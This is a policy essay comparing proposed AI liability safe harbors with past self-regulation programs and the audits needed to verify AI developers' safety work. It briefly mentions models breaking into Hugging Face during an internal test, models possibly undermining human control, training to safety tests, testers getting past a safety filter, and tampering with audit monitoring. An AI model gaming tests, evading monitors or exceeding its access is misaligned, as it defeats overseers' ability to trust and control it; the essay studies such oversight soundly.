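The federal bill covers harms that are much more ordinary. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI products make when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. If a model misread a scan and the doctor relied on it, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

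In return, the developer would publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it intends the model to behave. It would also tell professionals about the model's known limitations and failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and someone was harmed as a result, it would lose the protection for that harm. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

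Lummis argued that predictable standards would encourage safer development while leaving professionals in charge of their own judgment. Professionals need to know where a tool fails, and the bill would give developers a reason to tell them. But the bill only covers failures the developer knows about. Larkfield might find thirty failures in a year and have thirty deadlines to meet, while Oakmere, which hardly looks, might find two. No agency would check the documents against the model, so a court would examine the documents only after a patient or client had sued.

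VentureBeat reported other reservations from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project had advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it. He thought 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that firms might black out too much. A developer could also accept liability and keep its specification secret. If only careless firms did this, it would help distinguish them from careful ones, but a careful firm might do the same to protect valuable trade secrets.

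The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### California's private certifiers

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have required an outside examination before a developer received any protection. Under the bill, the state attorney general would license private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have a legal defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by its model. The certifiers would keep checking after a model's release and could withdraw certification, and the attorney general could revoke a certifier's license.

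This closely resembles Ball's proposal, and the argument for it is similar. Private specialists could update technical standards faster than a legislature can, and the state would only have to supervise the specialists. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, promoted this kind of independent verification. Oakmere could not qualify by writing its own undemanding protocol, because someone else would set the standard.

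The weakness is that developers would choose their certifier. Suppose one certifier catches 30 percent of empty joiners and another catches 10 percent, and that a firm caught faking loses its protection and pays the penalty of 300 from the worked example. Oakmere would lose 25 on average by faking its way through the first certifier's checks and gain 55 by faking its way through the second's, so it would choose the second. Larkfield could distinguish itself by choosing the stricter certifier, but only if customers and courts knew which one that was. The attorney general would have to spot the lax certifier, and might be unable to until a model certified by that certifier caused harm.

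The bill did not pass in 2025. It appears to have lapsed when the legislature's two-year session ended in 2026, so no developer had to decide whether to seek a certificate.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025 and already in use, describes one way to fulfill them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

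A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a risk framework, assess each model before release and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also agrees to report serious incidents and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators. Like SB 3444, the code relaxes some requirements for a model that resembles an earlier one. But the developer must generally have assessed the earlier model in full and judged its risks acceptable, which the Illinois exception did not require.

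Signing the code gives a company limited protection. Signers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has promised them more legal certainty and less paperwork. The Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not protect a company from lawsuits by people its models have harmed.

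The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the AI Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could therefore owe up to €600 million, which is a substantial penalty for signing without carrying out the commitments. But Oakmere would have risked very little in the first year, because the AI Office had said it would treat signers that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

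OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta's refusal to sign the code may not mean that it is a careless developer. xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, which suggests that a firm can object to the code for reasons other than avoiding safety work. Meta rejected all three chapters, so we can't tell from its refusal which part it disliked most. Mistral signed all three, although it had not published a Seoul framework by December 2025. The code mainly requires developers to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could meet that requirement without publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul.

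The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code of practice, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on volunteers to get information. But this also means that signing or refusing makes little difference to a firm, careful or careless, so its choice is a poor guide to how careful it is.

### Washington's reporting demand

The White House first demanded incident reports, then turned to leniency. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the Super Intelligence Force considered its October 9 order to report incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step.

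The demand matched the administration's position that month. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wanted to go further. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

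At its first formal meeting on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents during training and responding to them. Stan reported that the task force's charter gave it 120 days from that first meeting to settle how the government should handle the technology, a deadline that falls in mid-February 2027.

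### The advice of November 12

The task force met again on November 12. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, relies on an American official who asked not to be named because the meeting was private. According to the official, the task force told agencies that their standards for regulatory action over cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. It urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

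*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune, gives a narrower account, based on a statement from an administration spokesperson. It says officials discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, it mentions only progress on national standards for reporting incidents. It does not mention a 12-month limit.

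The difference matters to Larkfield because, on the Reuters account, the water plant could report an attack safely, but the developer whose model carried it out might get no protection. According to a notice on Newsroom America, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described the advice as recommendations on cyberattack liability, which could fit either account. Officials may well have discussed both kinds of company. But the evidence that the advice covered AI developers comes from an unnamed official, and Emergent wrongly describes it as an official announcement made on November 14.

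If the advice does cover developers, a careless one could easily benefit. It would have to report an incident, but none of these accounts specifies which incidents count, how soon a firm must report them or what the report must contain. No one would check whether the developer had looked for other incidents. Oakmere could wait until an outsider was about to expose a breach, report it first and ask for leniency. Larkfield has found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but nothing has gone wrong yet, so its finding might not count as an incident.

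The protection would also be narrow. It would not bind private plaintiffs or state officials, and federal regulators could choose whether to follow the advice. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) decision matters most because the agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders and attended the meeting. Ferguson could follow the advice by dropping part of that inquiry. If the FTC protects only new reports, a company that hid an incident until November would be treated better than Anthropic, which reported in October without any promise of leniency.

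The 12 months could mean either that agencies will permanently protect reports they receive during the year or that they will only hold off from acting until it ends. Under the second reading, Larkfield could report in March 2027 and be investigated that December, with its own report as the main evidence. A cautious lawyer would assume the second reading until an agency confirmed the first in writing.

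### Can liability and leniency work together?

金融界 calls the November advice a reversal. The tone did reverse, but a government can in principle threaten firms that stay silent and be lenient with those that report. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme depends on doing both.

In Washington, no one knows how much a developer should expect to lose by staying silent. The October demand specified no penalty, and legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the government to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does. Courts also have few precedents for deciding how careful developers must be, or how to divide blame between a developer and its customer. In the earlier example of a $40 million fine, staying silent cost the developer $10 million on average. If there is only an even chance that a court would hold it responsible, that falls to $5 million, and an agency would have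 to reduce the fine below that to get the developer to confess. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make liability more certain and therefore leniency more valuable, especially for firms whose agents are likely to break into things.

Companies already use the safe harbor in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the model for one of the AI proposals described earlier, but the Act was due to lapse in December 2026. Unlike the November advice, it is a statute, so companies can rely on it even if an official changes their mind.

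The task force could get verification through the separate accord that six companies signed in September. On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is still nonbinding. If agencies offered leniency only when auditors confirmed that the firms had searched for incidents and reported what they found, Oakmere would have to do that work to qualify. Neither account of the November meeting mentions tying leniency to audits.

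### The five offers compared

The last column of the table assumes that Oakmere does only as much safety work as each offer forces it to do.

| Offer and status in December 2026 | What the firm must do | Who checks | What it is protected from | How it loses the protection | Could Oakmere get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release, unless an exception or shortcut applies | Nobody before a disaster; a court afterward | Liability for critical harm | A court finds intent, recklessness or an unmet condition | Yes, by following a weak protocol |
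| RISE Act (bill in Congress) | Publish a model card and specification, disclose known failures and update within 30 days | A court, if someone sues | Civil suits over errors when professionals use the product | Misses an update that causes harm, or commits reckless or willful misconduct | Yes, and the less it tests, the less it has to disclose |
| California SB 813 (apparently lapsed) | Meet a private certifier's standards | The certifier, under the attorney general | Some suits over injury and property damage, through a legal defense | The certifier withdraws its certificate | Only if it finds a lax certifier |
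| EU Code of Practice (in use) | Assess models, send results to the AI Office and report serious incidents | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Some regulatory uncertainty and possibly part of a fine, but no lawsuits | Breaks its commitments, and may be fined under the AI Act | Easily in the first year; at the risk of a large fine since August 2026 |
| Task force advice (nonbinding) | Report serious incidents, on terms not yet published | Nobody so far | Action by federal regulators that follow the advice | The 12 months end or an agency changes its mind | Yes, by reporting what outsiders are about to find |

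## What kind of firm joined similar programs in other industries?

No AI safe harbor has run long enough for anyone to know whether the firms that join it are safer than the rest. Other industries have had comparable programs since the 1980s, and researchers have tracked thousands of the chemical plants, power companies and factories that took part.

If a program's members have half as many recorded violations as firms outside it, they may have been better firms before they joined, joining may have improved them, or inspectors may just visit them less. For example, if half of all inspections turn up a violation, a factory that goes from four inspections a year to two will go from two recorded violations a year to one, on average, without changing how it operates.

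A program that attracts better firms helps identify them even if joining doesn't change their behavior, but lighter inspection is justified only if members' conduct warrants it. The familiar comparison with aviation can't settle whether members are better or whether joining changes them, because the US program for reporting aviation incidents began in 1975 and still had no formal national evaluation almost thirty years later, as Toffel and Short note in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008).

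### Dirtier chemical companies and cleaner utilities

In the earlier worked example, membership identified the careless firm when Oakmere valued protection much more than Larkfield did. Something similar seems to have happened in the chemical industry.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation. Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could satisfy the waste-reduction code by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. A decade later, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

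King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the norm for plants of that size making similar products. Firms that polluted more than normal were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. So were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in the dirtier parts of the industry, which, like the heavy polluters, had more to gain from looking responsible.

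However, members of the trade association had to take part in the program. A company that already belonged in 1989 had to adopt the codes or leave, so most of the 130 members in 1990 had not chosen Responsible Care on its merits. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but the link was weaker. King and Lenox add that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. An AI developer that searches hard for hazards could likewise look more dangerous because it finds more of them.

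The cleaner electric utilities were the first to join the Climate Challenge, a program that the US Department of Energy ran with the industry from 1995 to 2000. Each utility chose its own greenhouse gas goal and reported on it every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their goals and could leave at any time. The industry hoped to show that the government did not need to regulate it.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary environmental program at its launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The members included both the group that had invested the most in controlling air pollution before the program began (the early joiners) and the group that had invested the least (the late joiners). The utilities that never joined were in between.

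Political pressure, as well as care, led utilities to join early. The early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. The late joiners faced less of this pressure, but by then staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit group named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. The utilities' behavior fits the prediction from the worked example, where suspicion of firms that stayed out gave Oakmere a reason to join and fake the work.

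### Confessing to paperwork

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy is closer to the AI proposals than either of these programs because it offers lower penalties to firms that report their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities did so between 1997 and 2003.

Most of the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-reporting policy were minor. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy in the two years to September 2000 with 551 companies that had broken environmental laws and not used it. The users were more often large companies, and they were more likely to disclose failures to meet reporting requirements than breaches of emission limits or permits. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the violations firms disclosed with those the EPA found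 itself.

The policy's terms help explain this. Stafford (2007) points out in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* that the EPA does not forgive the part of a fine that takes back what the firm gained by breaking the law. The EPA can therefore forgive nearly the whole fine for a factory that forgot to file a form, because it gained almost nothing, but a factory that saved millions by not installing a filter still has to pay those millions. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm. An AI safe harbor with similar terms might bring in many reports of late paperwork and few like Larkfield's.

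### Admitting firms on their record

Two other programs, the EPA's National Environmental Performance Track and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) Voluntary Protection Programs, admitted only sites with good records and inspected them less often.

The EPA's Inspector General found that most members of Performance Track had better than average records on compliance and toxic releases (EPA, 2007). Some did not, and the Inspector General warned that they reduced the value of the program's brand. According to Toffel and Short, the EPA had promoted that brand by giving members posters, flags and draft letters of congratulation for governors to sign, regardless of their later results.

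But an entry test based on past records uses information the agency already has, and AI developers have no long compliance record to test.

### Did members improve?

The chemical industry's toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous they were, fell by nearly half over the ten years that King and Lenox studied. Firms inside and outside the Responsible Care program could both point to real progress, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

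King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have relaxed once they had its protection. None of the four main statistical models shows any sign that joining helped. In two of them, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the other two, which compared each firm or plant with itself over time, the difference could have been due to chance.

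In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had replaced the program's old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on an impartial check that members comply.

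In the Climate Challenge, utilities that joined early reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than outsiders did. Late joiners did not, and the difference between the two groups was hidden in the average for all members, which was not significantly better than that of outsiders.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho's estimate of how much the early joiners improved is hard to believe. It implies that joining early would take an average utility from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of 70 percent in four years. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size, but joining may not have caused it. Their model is meant to separate the effect of joining from the traits that led firms to join, but the early joiners were already investing in cleaner plants and might have continued without joining. It is also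 unclear whether signing the White House commitments caused the higher scores of the AI companies that signed first.

### What a confession predicted

Toffel and Short tested whether firms that used the Audit Policy later performed better. They matched 688 facilities that had reported a violation with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They followed the full sample of 19,986 facilities for up to five years after the report. For facilities that had to report toxic emissions, they counted accidental releases, such as spills and ruptured tanks.

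The table compares changes at facilities that reported a violation with changes at similar facilities that did not report one. A clean record means regulators had not cited the facility in the year of the report or the two years before.

| Facilities that reported a violation | Accidental releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | Down 20% | Down 17% |
| With a clean record | Down 23% | Down 23% |
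| Without a clean record | Down 7%, which could be chance | No clear change |

A clean facility that confessed therefore did better afterward than an equally clean one that kept quiet. The EPA could not have predicted this from the facilities' records, which were the same. Among facilities with poor records, a confession predicted little. (The difference between the two groups in accidental releases narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.)

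This is the best evidence from any of these programs that a safe harbor can help a regulator tell careful firms from careless ones. It doesn't prove that reporting made anyone safer, since a factory that hires a better safety manager may both report its violations and have fewer spills. That doesn't matter for identifying careful firms, because the agency only needs the reports to come from firms that are taking more care. In the version published three years later, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that self-reporting firms complied better with the law, and concluded that these firms had earned their lighter inspections.

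A firm with no intention of improving risked more by joining the EPA's program than by joining Responsible Care. It had to admit to breaking the law, which could draw inspectors' attention to whatever else it was hiding. Toffel and Short argue that regulators often weaken voluntary programs by making them so easy and pleasant to join that membership reveals nothing about a firm.

Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when states gave different kinds of protection to firms that audited themselves. Pollution tended to fall where the law barred a firm's audit from being used as evidence against it or gave the firm limited immunity. Pollution rose where immunity was sweeping, because firms had less reason to prevent it. The data cover whole industries, so they do not identify which firms changed. But the results support protecting the report rather than excusing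 the harm. Illinois SB 3444 would have excused the harm for the worst AI disasters.

### Fewer inspections, even after a death

The EPA never promised to inspect self-reporting facilities less, and some of its staff told Toffel and Short that a self-reported violation made them more suspicious. Inspections of these facilities still fell, and the table suggests that the EPA reduced them only where it had good reason to.

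Stafford's findings differ on this point. Stafford also found that self-reporters faced fewer inspections, but the facilities with poor records benefited most. Toffel and Short note that Stafford's study covered only two years, which may explain some of the difference. If Stafford is right, a careless factory could report a missing form and be inspected less often. That would be a bad outcome for the EPA, since Toffel and Short found no clear improvement at such factories.

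OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs are a more worrying case. They exempt members from routine inspections as long as they have thorough safety systems and low injury rates. The programs covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers by 2009, according to EHS Today's *OSHA to Evaluate VPP*.

That year Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined OSHA's files on 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety systems and decide whether it should stay in the program. The files contained no record that they had done so at any of the 30 sites. Some sites had committed safety violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. Some sites were still members even though they no longer qualified as exemplary.

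Thirty sites are a small share of 2,200, and a death can happen at a well-run workplace. OSHA's failure was that it had no record of checking whether each of the thirty was well run. The Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, announced in June 2009 that it would fix the problems and evaluate the program.

Four years later, the Department of Labor inspector general's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 13 percent of members had injury rates above their industry's average or had been cited for safety violations. OSHA had let most of them stay. Its rules could allow a site with an above-average injury rate to remain for up to six years.

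Even the 13 percent may be wrong, because the injury figures were unreliable. ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program* reported that auditors checked a sample of injury rates against the original documents, and 60 percent were off by more than half. The auditors chose the sample themselves, so the true share across the program could be higher or lower. OSHA replied that most sites had exemplary safety systems. It may be right, but it can't be sure, because it skips routine inspections at those sites and has poor injury data.

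### A few developers instead of thousands of factories

Responsible Care's failure to expel anyone is a warning for AI pledges that carry no penalty. King and Lenox contrast the program with nuclear power, where the scholar Joseph Rees judged self-regulation highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. An industry institute assesses the plants and has twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had few companies and less competition because of regulation.

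Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard. The White House announced no way to enforce the September accord, so an AI auditor in the nuclear institute's position would have no American regulator clearly ready to act. The European Commission comes closer to filling that role because it can fine developers.

Having so few developers makes it easier for officials to know each one, but much harder to measure whether a program works. Toffel and Short could find close matches for their 688 facilities among thousands of others. If three of six developers joined a safe harbor, there would be a one in twenty chance that every member had a better safety record than every outsider, even if joining had nothing to do with safety. Comparing early and late joiners may not help either, because six AI companies signed the September accord on the same afternoon, whereas the utilities joined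 over several years.

### Harms too rare to count

King and Lenox measured pollution instead of accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. The harms that most worry AI regulators are rarer still. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. A group of five careless developers would still have about a 36 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Officials who judged a safe harbor by whether its members had caused catastrophes could easily conclude that careless firms were safe.

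Near misses are more common than accidents, but they are a poor substitute for the pollution data. Federal law required chemical plants above a certain size to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers. If a safe harbor collected incidents only from its members, nobody could make that comparison for AI developers.

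### Standards that go out of date

King and Lenox used the same list of chemicals for all ten years of their data, from 1987 to 1996, because the chemicals' toxicity didn't change. Safety tests for AI models don't stay informative for that long, because a test that was demanding for one model may reveal nothing about the dangers of the next. Developers also rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

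The six years for which OSHA might keep an underperforming site would be far too long for an AI developer. A company that qualified in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT and before Anthropic existed, could have kept its place until December 2026. A factory's past injuries are some guide to its future ones because it usually makes much the same products from year to year, but a developer's next model may have dangerous abilities that none of its earlier models had.

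This also limits what officials could learn from a self-report. In Toffel and Short's study, a self-report was informative mainly when it came from a facility with a clean record, which the EPA could judge from years of inspections. If Larkfield and Oakmere each reported a hazard in the first year of an AI safe harbor, the agency running it would have no comparable record for either of them.

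## What would have to be verified, and by whom?

An agency with no record of past inspections would have to check each developer's current work. Suppose two developers, Larkfield and Oakmere, have joined a safe harbor and each has filed a safety document listing its tests and the hazards it found. A checker could ask five questions, listed roughly from easiest to hardest: whether the document exists, whether its statements are true, whether the tests were adequate, whether the company left out hazards it knew about, and whether it looked hard enough for others.

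### From reading the document to judging the search

Anyone can check that a document exists. METR worked out in this way which Seoul signers had published a safety framework.

To check that a document's statements are true, someone has to compare them with the company's records. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in an internal survey as a negative answer. METR also doubted that the survey was adequate evidence, partly because of its sample size and the lack of detail in its questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

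For many AI hazards, there is no agreement on what an adequate test is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, adds that good scores on safety tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. An auditor could therefore confirm that Larkfield ran forty tests without knowing whether those tests were adequate.

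Omissions are harder to find, because a checker who reads only what the company hands over can't see what is missing. Suppose Oakmere has 10,000 test logs, and 20 of them show its model attacking water pumps. A checker who picks 100 logs at random has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and picking 500 raises that to 64 percent. In the earlier worked example, a detection rate of about 24 percent was enough to keep Oakmere out. Reaching that rate here would take about 140 logs. But if Oakmere can delete the 20 logs before the checker arrives, a sample of any size will miss them.

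Effort is even harder to judge. Larkfield's testers got past its safety filter about once in forty tries. If Oakmere's filter has the same weakness and its testers try ten times, they have a 78 percent chance of never getting through. Oakmere could then truthfully report that it had tested the filter and found no way past it. With 200 tries, the chance of missing the weakness would be under 1 percent. A checker would need to know how many times the testers tried, how skilled they were and whether they followed up odd results.

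A developer that joins the safe harbor without doing much safety work can pass every check except those for omissions and effort. Oakmere can write a document, keep every statement in it true by promising little, and copy a respectable list of tests from another company. The checker has to discover any hazard that Oakmere found and hid. If Oakmere never looked for hazards, there is no omission to discover, so the checker can catch it only by judging how hard it searched.

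### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of frontier developers into four levels, by how much the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. The table applies the descriptions of these levels to a safe harbor.

| Level of assurance | Time and access | What an auditor could certify about a member | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability, and the company's documents roughly match its policies | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and what staff do |
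| Moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, records of incidents and computing use, and staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company ran the tests it described and did not report only the favorable results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and long-running concealment |
| High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any record or decision | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major training run or a serious safety gap | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
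| Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Oakmere would probably pass a limited audit, because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. Moderate assurance is the lowest level at which auditors could expect to catch an empty joiner. They would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to detect negligence and sloppiness. Oakmere would probably fail at this level if it had merely been lazy, but it might well pass if it had found a hazard and deleted the logs. Catching that deletion would take a high-assurance audit.

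In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, high assurance might be ready in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year. They recommended limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If a safe harbor required only limited assurance, its certificate would do little to distinguish Larkfield from Oakmere.

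The certificate should also cover the whole company. An auditor who examines the public product may miss a riskier version that only staff use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test with some safeguards turned off, so an audit of its public products could have been accurate and still missed the danger. Because companies change their systems often, Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse automatically once the facts behind it no longer hold.

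### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what outsiders can learn with roughly the access that a moderate audit would give them. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A developer whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check the results for danger, and Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this.

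The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

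Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a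 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public report therefore understated the acceleration, although its wording may have been literally true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

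### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

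Redactions would hamper a safe-harbor agency less than they hamper the public, provided the agency could read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Customers and insurers would still have to trust the auditor's judgment, but an auditor who has seen both versions can at least tell them whether the redactions were reasonable. METR was able to do this after its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

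Anthropic's control over the scope of the review is more worrying for a safe harbor. The company could refuse individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that split, which would have been a rough measure of the company's effort on safety, one of the hardest things to verify. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but an outsider can't tell. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do.

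METR also needs companies to invite it back, and it acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that its reliance on good relations with companies affected the project's design, for instance by leading it to let participants leave silently. If members of a safe harbor could leave an audit silently, their customers would go on assuming that the auditors had found nothing wrong.

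Inviting METR may nevertheless be some evidence of care. Oakmere would have more to fear than Larkfield from eleven weeks of outsiders reading its records, and screening depends on that difference. But Oakmere would have less to fear if it could cancel an awkward check or black out the evidence. To keep the invitation informative, the agency would have to take those powers away from the companies it audits.

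### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The September White House accord calls for external auditors but does not define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also lacks rules on independence and conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A developer could, for instance, hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them. These gaps are real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required accredited auditors.

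Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

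Despite these ties, METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic in both May and November. The complaint about authority is stronger, because Anthropic canceled a check. METR took no payment from the company for the November assessment, so banning fees would not have made it fully independent.

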